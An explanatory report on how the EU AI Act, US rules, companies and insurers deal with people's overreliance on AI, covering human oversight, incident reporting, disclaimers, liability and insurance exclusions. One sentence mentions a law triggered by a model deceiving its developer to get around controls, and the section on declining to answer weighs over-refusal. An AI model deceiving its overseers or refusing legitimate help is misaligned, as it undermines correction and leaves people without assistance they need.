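American lawmakers were still debating mandatory incident reports in late 2026, but the European Union had already passed a law requiring them. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also requires companies to prepare for overreliance on AI. Most of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, which recognises people by their faces or other physical features. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate for safety, such as medical devices.

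The Act calls the developer a "provider". A deployer is any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, according to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. A hospital that uses diagnostic software is therefore a deployer, but someone at home who asks a chatbot about replacing table salt is not.

### Designing systems that people can oversee

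The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It sets out five abilities that overseers must have, which the table compares with ways oversight has failed.

| What overseers must be able to do | Failure it could prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and watch for anomalies | Misjudging what it can do, or missing a malfunction | Attention fades when failures are rare |
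| Remain aware of automation bias | Following a wrong recommendation | Trained people still follow bad advice |
| Interpret its output correctly | Reading a similarity score as a probability of guilt | The overseer lacks other evidence to compare it with |
| Disregard or reverse its output | Accepting a result they doubt | Overriding takes too long or is risky for the overseer |
| Stop it in a safe state | Letting a harmful action continue | The system acts faster than a person can |

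Laws rarely name a psychological bias. Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, but it requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it. A developer could arguably satisfy that wording with a prominent warning that changed nobody's decisions. Even training about the bias prevented only some errors in an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux (2025) proposes that the Act's technical standards refer to research on automation bias. These standards detail how developers can meet a legal requirement, so they could call for evidence that a design helps people catch errors. They could also recommend designs such as the cues that raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

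Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each would spot 60 percent of false matches. If their judgments are independent, both will miss 16 percent. If the second person looks at the same two photos and spots only a quarter of the false matches the first missed, both will miss 30 percent. Separate verification therefore matters, although two people who work apart can still be fooled by the same resemblance.

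The EU or a member state can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception could remove the check where people need it most.

### Whether people can do what the rules ask

The researcher Ben Green objects that people often cannot perform the oversight that rules like these assume. If he is right, an oversight rule can make matters worse. An agency might adopt a system it would otherwise reject, on the grounds that somebody will catch the mistakes, and then blame the overseer when nobody does.

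Much of the evidence supports him. The students in Skitka's study followed most of the wrong directives they received, although they had reliable instruments to check. A company declared a language test invalid only if two British reviewers agreed, yet the reviewers confirmed more than half of the flags from software that had flagged 97 percent of recordings.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an institution would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, and the decision would then need democratic review and approval. This would suit errors that are easiest to see across many cases, such as flags on nearly every language test or sudden cuts to many people's care hours in Arkansas.

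Institutional review is less useful for errors in a single case. No evaluation of face-recognition software could have shown Detroit's police where Robert Williams was when the watches disappeared, so somebody still had to check his whereabouts. That is a good reason to combine Green's proposal with individual oversight instead of replacing one with the other.

Defenders of Article 14 can also reply that it requires the developer to build the system with the human overseer in mind, not just to put a person in the loop. People sometimes oversee AI well. In the trial of the lung pathology model, for example, pathologists adopted only one in ten of its errors.

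The two sides could settle much of this for a given system by measuring how often its overseers catch errors. Suppose a benefits agency tests a system that is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and finds that its staff catch 30 percent of the errors planted in realistic files. Undetected errors would then affect 3.5 percent of decisions, and the agency could decide whether that is acceptable before approving the system. Neither Article 14 nor the rules for deployers set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

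### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. These organisations must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed poses a serious enough risk, they must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using it.

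The requirements for authority and support address causes that a developer can't control. An employee with too many files to process lacks the time to disagree, and a regulator could reasonably treat time as part of the "necessary support". But Article 26 contains nothing specific about workload, and it lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the developer's oversight measures. It also doesn't mention the kind of fear that leads American doctors to follow an opioid risk score.

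Police face additional rules when they search recorded images for a suspect's face. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the system's output. They must also record each use in the police file and report every year on their use of such systems. Those reports could show how many searches police run, a figure missing from most American records of wrongful arrests. Police need authorisation from a judge or a similar authority within 48 hours for a targeted search for a suspect, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime.

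The European ban on relying "solely" on the output might not have protected Williams. Detective Bussa had both a match and an identification from a photo lineup, so he could have argued that he was relying on two pieces of evidence. Detroit's settlement is better aimed at the mistake in this case because it rules out an arrest warrant based on a match and a lineup together, though the European rule covers many more police forces.

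Deployers must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make a decision about them, which would help job and loan applicants challenge mistakes. Separate rules govern what the police must tell a suspect.

### The delay until 2027 and 2028

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

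| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | In force since 2 February 2025, amended from 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight and deployers' duties for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Full compliance for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The last row reflects an exemption for high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin to apply. The Act will cover such a system only if its design later changes significantly, and the company can go on selling new copies of the same model. A program that screens job applications could therefore stay outside the oversight rules for years, while a competing program launched in 2028 would have to comply.

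The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes. It could discourage a redesign that would make errors easier to catch, if regulators counted that as a significant change. But developers update AI products often, so many systems may lose the exemption quickly.

### A weaker duty to train staff

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 is much broader, because it covers developers and deployers of all AI systems. It would apply to a European law firm whose staff draft with a chatbot, even though the chatbot would not normally count as high-risk. It is also aimed at the first step towards overreliance, which is misjudging what the system can do.

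The original article required organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures that "support the development" of literacy, considering what their staff already know and whom the system will affect. The new text adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in any individual. The EU said it made the change because one strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small companies in particular.

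Training is still compulsory in some form. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the new duty as an "obligation of means": an organisation must make an effort but need not achieve a result. A law firm that did nothing would be in breach, but one that showed its staff a short video might comply even if they still could not recognise an invented case.

How much this matters depends on what training can achieve. Even a short course might have helped Stephen Aarons, who said he had not understood how much AI could hallucinate, but it would have helped the Louisiana lawyer less, because he already knew that Claude had invented quotations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must now publish practical examples of how to comply. These examples would be more useful if they included exercises with planted errors, because an organisation can use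 these to see which errors its staff miss.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happen. A serious incident leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
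- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The developer must report as soon as it finds a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach that harms people across several countries. The developer must then investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

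Deployers who identify a serious incident must immediately tell the developer, and then the authorities, because the developer often can't see what people did with its system's output. But a deployer may also be unaware of an incident. For example, a hospital that never rechecks its scans will not discover which patients a wrong reading harmed.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In practice it may cover very little before December 2027, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until then. The exemption for older systems appears to extend to incident reports.

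### Overreliance that need not be reported

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples of AI systems causing harm through a person's decision. In one, a system misreads a medical image and a doctor follows it to a wrong diagnosis (an error of commission). In another, a system wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and the doctor misses an illness that would otherwise have been easy to identify (an error of omission). Both harms can count as serious incidents even though a doctor made the final decision.

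The draft excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". Developers could use this wording to leave out many cases of overreliance by blaming the doctor. But Article 14 requires them to design with automation bias in mind, so it would be odd to treat a doctor's acceptance of a plausible wrong answer as unexpected. The draft also includes incidents caused by reasonably foreseeable misuse. The final guidance could remove the doubt by stating that ordinary overreliance is foreseeable.

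The health examples are less helpful than they look, because AI systems that are medical devices have a separate reporting regime, and Article 73 requires their developers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The EU's medical device law has its own definition of an incident, which the draft quotes. It includes inadequate information from the manufacturer and user errors caused by a device's ergonomic features. On this point the older law covers overreliance more clearly than the AI Act.

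Under the draft, a breach of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. The next table applies the draft to several kinds of harm, assuming they happen in the EU once all the rules are in force. The answers are interpretations, and a regulator or court could disagree with some of them.

| Event | Reportable under Article 73? | Main reason |
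|---|---|---|
| A lawyer files a brief with invented cases | No | A general chatbot is normally not high-risk, and the loss is mostly money |
| Police arrest one innocent person after a false match | Probably not | The breach of rights is not on a large scale |
| A face-recognition system often misidentifies people from one ethnic group | Yes | The draft gives almost this example |
| An algorithm wrongly cuts many disabled people's care | Probably | Many people are affected, and some may suffer serious harm to their health |
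| A person dies after following a chatbot's advice about medicine | Unclear | Death is serious enough, but the chatbot may not be high-risk |
| A nurse notices a dangerous recommendation and ignores it | No | Nobody is harmed |

The Commission wants reports to give early warning of harmful patterns. But if each wrongful arrest caused by a false match falls below the reporting threshold, the authorities may learn of a pattern only after somebody else has found it. The Commission argues that without the threshold, authorities would receive many reports that need no action. That concern is fair, but a short standard form for smaller cases could reduce the work.

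The status of the chatbot in the fifth row depends heavily on the purpose its developer states. OpenAI's terms exclude diagnosis and treatment, but people ask ChatGPT about their health anyway. A classification based on the stated purpose will therefore miss some of the uses in which people rely on a chatbot too much. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, not covered by the draft guidance, to report serious incidents.

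A developer's claims about accuracy can also affect what it must report. Under the draft, a system malfunctions if it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. If a developer states that its software finds 95 percent of tumours and a hospital discovers that it finds 88 percent, the software has malfunctioned. If the developer had stated 85 percent, the same software would be performing as documented, although it missed the same patients. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to make honest claims, but also to make very cautious ones. The draft partly addresses this problem by treating misclassifications as incidents in their own right.

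### Many small harms

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined how reporting rules handle harms that are small individually but large in total. They drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for psychological harm from chatbots, because it is hard to say, for any single conversation, whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

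OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs linked to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This figure does not show that ChatGPT caused their difficulties. But if ChatGPT made even a small share of these users worse, the total harm could be serious even if no single conversation met the threshold for a report.

Gomez and colleagues also criticise SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced AI models. Some of its thresholds apply only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Invented citations and wrongful arrests fall far below these thresholds. One of the law's triggers requires no confirmed harm, but it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which is much closer to the Hugging Face breach than to overreliance.

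The paper's first remedy is to assess incidents with the same cause together. EU law already requires banks and other financial firms to do this with related computer failures. In the test, the cases of psychological harm were severe enough to escalate when grouped. However, the paper also reports that no single type of harm in the group reached the required level on its severity scale, even though the criteria were designed for this problem.

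Their second remedy is to monitor a continuing harm and act when it rises abnormally, as banks do with losses from fraud. Suppose a hospital's audits find that staff accept an average of 20 wrong AI recommendations a month. The count would exceed 35 by chance in only about one month in 1,000, so 40 would be a good reason to investigate, even if none of the 40 patients suffered serious harm. This approach would suit overreliance well because it can reveal a gradual decline in checking. But it treats the usual level as normal, so somebody must first decide whether 20 is acceptable. It also requires audits, because undetected errors can't be counted.

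The public can report incidents too. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. They found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They also recommend an independent body to investigate the causes of major incidents, as transport already has. Reports from the public would be particularly useful for detecting overreliance. The disabled people in Arkansas, for example, knew something was wrong long before the agency or its supplier did.

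### Who bears responsibility

| Rule or action | User | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court rules on checking citations | Must check | Firm may share the penalty | No duty |
| Detroit's face-recognition settlement | Detective must find other evidence | Police force must enforce the rules | No duty |
| Autopilot recall | No new duty | Not applicable | Had to provide a remedy |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | No duty | Must support training | Must support training |
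| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Does the overseeing | Must choose and support overseers | Must design for oversight |
| Incident reporting (Article 73) | No duty | Must tell the developer and authorities | Must report and investigate |
| SB 53 | No duty | No duty | Must report |

The rules on court filings put nearly all the responsibility on the user, who can easily check a citation and has a professional duty to do so. That makes much less sense when the user is a driver with two seconds to react or a patient who can't judge medical advice. In those cases, the developer can often prevent more harm with less effort.

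*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act divides responsibility unevenly, and that its focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A developer can make an override button easy to find, but the employer decides how many files each person must process and what happens to someone who presses the button too often. The paper also says the awareness requirement will probably be hard to enforce. A regulator can inspect a warning screen but can't easily prove that an overseer was unaware of automation bias when she accepted a particular recommendation.

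Shared responsibility can also leave gaps. If a hospital fails to catch dangerous advice from its software, the developer can blame the hospital's staffing and the hospital can blame the developer's instructions. Logs help settle such disputes, but six months of logs may not be enough if doctors discover an illness a year later.

### General laws and existing duties

Most American responses to overreliance have dealt with one sector at a time and enforced existing duties. Lawyers already had to read the cases they cited. Road-safety law already allowed a recall of Autopilot, and the states suing OpenAI accuse it of misleading its customers. The Kentucky judge who objected to arrests based on an uncorroborated match relied on the US Constitution.

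Existing duties can be enforced sooner than new rules. Judge Castel fined Schwartz and LoDuca less than four months after they filed their brief, while the EU's oversight rules will first apply more than three years after the AI Act entered into force. But existing duties don't cover everyone. Unlike a lawyer, who owes duties to a court and a client, someone who asks a chatbot about medicine at home has no professional duty to verify the answer, and there may be nobody else with a duty to check it for them.

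The AI Act is the clearest counterexample to this pattern, since it creates new duties across many sectors. SB 53 is another, although it targets much larger harms. But the Omnibus moved the AI Act partway back towards regulation by sector. It exempted AI in machinery from the Act's main requirements and required the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law. The Commission can also relax the Act's requirements for other regulated products if the laws on those products protect people equally well.

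This may be sensible for a factory robot, whose safety inspectors know how people use it, but a general chatbot is harder to regulate by sector because it gives legal, medical and tax advice. The Omnibus instead gave the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that run on their own developer's model, as ChatGPT does. The office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and impose penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to comply. But the office can enforce only the Act's duties, and few of those concern overreliance on a chatbot that is not high-risk.

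## How firms and insurers respond

The EU's AI Office has few powers over reliance on an ordinary chatbot, so the response depends largely on companies. Some measures make harm less likely, such as a design that helps users notice wrong answers. Others only change who pays, such as a contract that makes the customer cover the cost of a chatbot's errors. Moving the cost can still prevent harm if whoever pays is able to reduce the risk. A hospital that pays for its software's mistakes has a reason to test the software, which a patient harmed by those mistakes usually can't do.

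### Medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models' answers include a medical disclaimer. In early 2025 they tested models released since 2022 by asking each one 500 common patient questions, three times per question. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, included a disclaimer in 26.3 percent of its answers. The average was 12.4 percent for models from 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. Two of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never included one.

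These figures use a strict definition, counting only answers that stated the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count, although it is arguably more useful. So the decline doesn't show that models stopped suggesting that people see a doctor. The researchers also queried the models through a programming interface, so they would have missed any permanent notice that an app displays near its chat box.

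Even the 2022 model gave a disclaimer in only 0.3 percent of its answers about drug safety and interactions, a subject close to what Bowen Wan asked about, compared with 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images, and report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match their breakdown. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers for 26.9 percent of mammograms, 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and 26 percent of skin images. Averaging its rates with those of the other three 2025 models, which almost never added disclaimers, gives about 10 percent.

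Nobody outside the companies knows why disclaimers became rarer. In the image tests, more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, suspects a commercial motive. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, he told O'Donnell that leaving out disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice, and said, "It's increasing the usage."

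### Whether warnings change behaviour

Restoring disclaimers might not help much. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of warnings in clinical decisions. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a research review that found labels may be a weak safeguard on chatbots that organisations offer as advisers.

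In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 invented chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. In each of the five conversations with wrong advice, between 11 and 36 percent of participants thought the advice was accurate. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants said they would seek a second opinion. This is weak evidence about disclaimers, because the conversations also differed in other ways and participants only said what they would do.

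A disclaimer can make a product look more respectable. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, an older experiment, one participant liked the disclaimer because it showed that "you're a real company", but most said it reminded them to be careful.

The main weakness of a general warning is that it doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a general warning persuades a user to check 150 answers at random. She will find about 15 errors. If the chatbot instead flags 150 answers, including 60 of the wrong ones, she will find 60 errors with the same effort. If she discards the 150 answers without checking them, she will lose about 135 good answers with the general warning and 90 with the flags. Both kinds of warning can therefore cause underreliance, but a general one causes more of it for each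 error prevented.

### Terms of use and liability

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI updated its usage policies, which forbid people to use its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* saved before the update already contained this clause. Some lawyers celebrated the update as a ban on legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, and that OpenAI said it had not changed how the model behaves.

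The clause may matter more in court. The law firm Baker Donelson's briefing *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* interprets the revisions as an attempt to limit liability. One lawyer told Bloomberg Government that the wording makes a malpractice claim harder, because the user would need something like an agreement to provide legal advice. Another said that OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking its terms, though he doubted that the wording would be a sufficient defence. He expected the wording to hurt people without lawyers most, because they will keep asking ChatGPT for legal advice.

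Taken literally, the clause prohibits many of the personal health questions people ask ChatGPT without a doctor involved, yet OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health the following January. A company that wanted to stop this kind of use would build the limit into the product.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Other developers offer similar terms.

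Suppose a developer has 100 customers who each pay $20,000 a year, and its contracts cap its liability to each customer at that amount. Each customer has a 10 percent chance of losing $1 million because of a wrong output. A $500,000 improvement that cuts the chance to 4 percent would save the customers $6 million on average. The developer would save only $120,000 on average, even if it had to pay up to the cap for every loss. It might still make the improvement to protect its reputation or win customers, but the reduction in liability would not cover the cost.

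Developers accept more liability when it helps them sell their products. CSIS reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google protect business customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims of wrongful death, bodily injury or defamation. Wan's parents make a similar complaint, that OpenAI's rules protect copyright more firmly than health. However, the cost of a lawsuit over copied text may also be easier to estimate than the cost of one over a death.

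### Designs that slow people down

Product design can help users catch errors. One method is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts a quick, habitual judgment and makes the person think. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. An AI product could delay its answer, prompt users to write down their own first, or make them consider why the answer might be wrong.

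Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such features in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the features reduced overreliance significantly compared with ordinary explanations of the AI's advice, but that users tended to find the most effective ones frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Too much interruption can also overload people and make them perform worse.

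This is a serious obstacle for a company that judges features by user satisfaction. In an ordinary product test, the feature that prevented the most errors could easily get the worst ratings. The results also would not show the errors it prevented unless the company had planted errors in the test.

Explanations are a more pleasant safeguard against overreliance but a less reliable one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. A language model can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer, and the argument may not reflect how the model reached it. Showing sources worked better because it reduced reliance on incorrect answers and increased reliance on correct ones, though by less than explanations did.

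People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, so a developer who removes the contradictions without removing the errors makes the errors harder to notice. A product could generate several answers and show where they disagree, though that would not expose a mistake the model makes every time.

Firms can also have their systems express uncertainty. Ibrahim and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Kim and others, suggest that phrases such as "I'm not sure, maybe..." could help people decide how far to rely on an answer. But participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. The phrases also help only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones, and models are poor at estimating their own chances of success.

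A product could also interrupt users only when they seem to have stopped thinking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people did three tasks with a chatbot that sometimes gave them plausible misinformation. Those who overrelied most tended to skip reading the task properly and copy whole paragraphs from the chatbot, while those who overrelied least read the task carefully. A program could ask for a check when somebody pastes a long passage straight into a report. Pasting is only a rough sign of overreliance, though, since people also paste text they have already checked.

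### Declining to answer

A model abstains when it declines to answer a question because its answer is too likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot would answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. A more cautious version declines 200 of the 1,000, including 120 it would have got wrong. It gives 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so accuracy on answered questions rises from 80 to 90 percent.

The cautious version gives 120 fewer wrong answers but also 80 fewer right ones. It is better if a wrong answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. Questions about drug doses easily meet that condition, but requests for birthday party ideas do not, so a sensible product would decline to answer more often on some subjects than on others.

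Commercial pressure discourages developers from making chatbots more cautious. Users notice when a chatbot refuses to answer but may never discover that an answer was wrong, so a cautious chatbot can seem less capable than a rival that guesses. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the people who rate models' answers during training often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" also encourage developers to build models that guess.

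The pressure to make AI tools always give an answer should be weaker when the buyer bears the consequences of mistakes. A law firm that has already apologised to a judge for citing an invented case might prefer a research tool that finds nothing to one that makes up another. Someone using a free chatbot at home has less information for making that choice. Refusals can also do harm if they send people to a worse source or leave them without help.

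### What organisations change after an incident

After an incident, an organisation can withdraw the system, limit its use, require people to review its output, or train its staff. There is little public evidence of how long these changes last. The table includes the closest evidence from the cases above, although the code reviews and the training did not follow an incident.

| Response | How it can fail | Closest evidence |
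|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The system returns, or staff switch to another tool | Organisations removed a product, feature or dataset after 47 of 1,060 incidents |
| Narrower scope | Staff ignore the limit | Detroit police ran 28 face-recognition searches in 2024 and nine in 2025 |
| Human review | There is more output than reviewers can handle | People reviewed 89 percent of code changes at one company at first, and 68 percent later |
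| Staff training | Trained people still miss errors | Physicians with 20 hours of training scored 14 points lower when half of the advice contained errors |

Detroit is the best evidence of a lasting change, but a federal court can enforce the city's rules until 2028, and few employers face similar enforcement. If the number of searches stays low after 2028, that will be stronger evidence that the police have changed their habits.

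The trial shows that training was not enough, but because it had no untrained group, it can't show whether the physicians would have done even worse without training.

Some responses, such as Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government, compensate a victim or a client without changing how people work. The refund might have made the firm more careful, but establishing that would require checking its later reports.

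### Exclusions for generative AI

American businesses usually buy commercial general liability insurance, which covers them when someone sues over an injury, damaged property or certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Many policies do not mention AI, so they may cover harm from it by default, which insurers call "silent" cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risks are covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by the Hindustan Times.

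In January 2026 insurers gained a standard way to remove this cover, through three optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes policy wording for insurers across the country, published the exclusions.

| Form | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
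| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

By April, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and W. R. Berkley had filed to use ISO's generative AI exclusion forms or their own equivalents (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage.

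The headline about "thousands" of policies is based on a count of state filings by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. Rosanes describes the count in more detail in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. By 31 July 2026 the marketplace had found 4,078 records of exclusions, 2,369 of them in force. These records are permissions to use a form, and one insurer can file in many states, so the count does not establish that thousands of policies contain an exclusion. The number of such policies could be much higher or lower. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal (2026) that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

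Some insurers may never use the option to exclude AI. AIG says it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, and CSIS reports that the company has no current plans to apply the exclusion. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers, saying that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to buy cover elsewhere.

AI exclusions can be broad. Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the forms' definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system able to create "content or responses". An insurer might argue that this includes software few people would call generative. However, National Law Review's *Insurance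 When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* points out that courts tend to interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer.

The ISO forms matter less for invented citations, because a lawyer's mistakes usually come under professional liability insurance, where other exclusions apply. W. R. Berkley has an exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover that removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. It also applies to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A consultant who relied on a subcontractor's report without knowing that a chatbot had written it could lose cover for any resulting claims.

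### Why insurers hesitate

Insurers find AI risk hard to price partly because they can't see how their customers use AI. A company that reviews every output and one that reviews nothing may look the same on an application form. If both pay the same premium, the careful company pays more relative to its risk, which gives it a reason to leave.

A second difficulty is that many customers rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see more than 130, so it needs roughly $10 million to $13 million to pay them. If all the losses come from a fault in one shared model, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer faces a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion.

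Overreliance makes shared losses more likely. If customers all skip the same check because the model has been accurate so far, they will all miss a fault that many of them would have caught before it did harm had they each checked the output independently.

CSIS adds that the size of a typical loss is unclear. The cases it lists range from C$812 over Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content, but that explanation doesn't fit the copyright settlement or the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake. Insurers might find the risk easier to price if they separated these causes.

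### How insurance could change the use of AI

When an insurer excludes harm caused by AI from a policy, the business has to pay for that harm itself. The exclusion doesn't make the AI system any safer, but it may lead the business to check more carefully or stop using the system. This works badly if the business couldn't afford to pay.

Suppose a clinic's AI note-taker has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $1 million claim, and carefully reviewing every note would halve that chance. An insurer that covers the clinic could lower the premium by about $10,000 in return for the review. An uninsured clinic with only $200,000 to lose would save an average of just $2,000 a year by reviewing the notes, so it would have less reason to be careful, and an injured patient might receive only a fifth of what the clinic owed.

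The discount works only if the insurer can tell whether the reviews happen. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) notes that underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, now ask for evaluation results and plans for human review. The answers can become warranties, which an insurer may later use to deny a claim. This gives a company a strong reason not to promise reviews its staff don't do. If it breaks the promise anyway, the person it harmed may not be compensated.

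Insurance may also favour keeping a person involved, even if that person barely checks the AI's work. A National Law Review article describes a hypothetical case in which an AI note-taker invents a detail, and a doctor misses the error and fatally misdiagnoses the patient. Malpractice insurance should cover this, unless the policy has an AI exclusion. Cover would be less certain if the false note had triggered a prescription without anyone reading it. A hospital could respond by reviewing notes carefully, or by having a busy doctor click "approve" on every one.

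Specialist policies for AI exist, though they are small. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often test an AI system in simulations before they cover it, which amounts to an outside audit. According to Independent Agent, the start-up Testudo planned to cover injuries from people's reliance on AI output, but promised customers no "invasive, time-consuming audits". Skipping audits makes its policy easier to sell but leaves Testudo less able to reward careful customers.

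CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States. That is still mostly a forecast, since CSIS also says that existing business policies generally cover AI. Its best argument is that fire insurers helped create American building codes and cyber insurers influenced how companies protected their computers. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify what their customers did.

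### Who should do the checking

Developers argue that users have to check answers because only they know what is at stake. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can't tell whether a question about contract law comes from a student or someone about to sign a lease. It can't check every answer, and strict refusals would deny people information that is mostly useful. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, wrote that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional advice" but helps people understand legal and health information. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Bloomberg Government that people have some responsibility to understand that a chatbot is not their doctor or lawyer.

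Critics reply that companies build and sell chatbots in ways that discourage checking. The answers are fluent and confident, and disclaimers have become rare. Ibrahim and colleagues also criticise typing indicators and text that appears word by word, because these make software seem more like a person. The researchers accept that teaching people about AI can help, but argue that it will achieve less and less if the products encourage overreliance.

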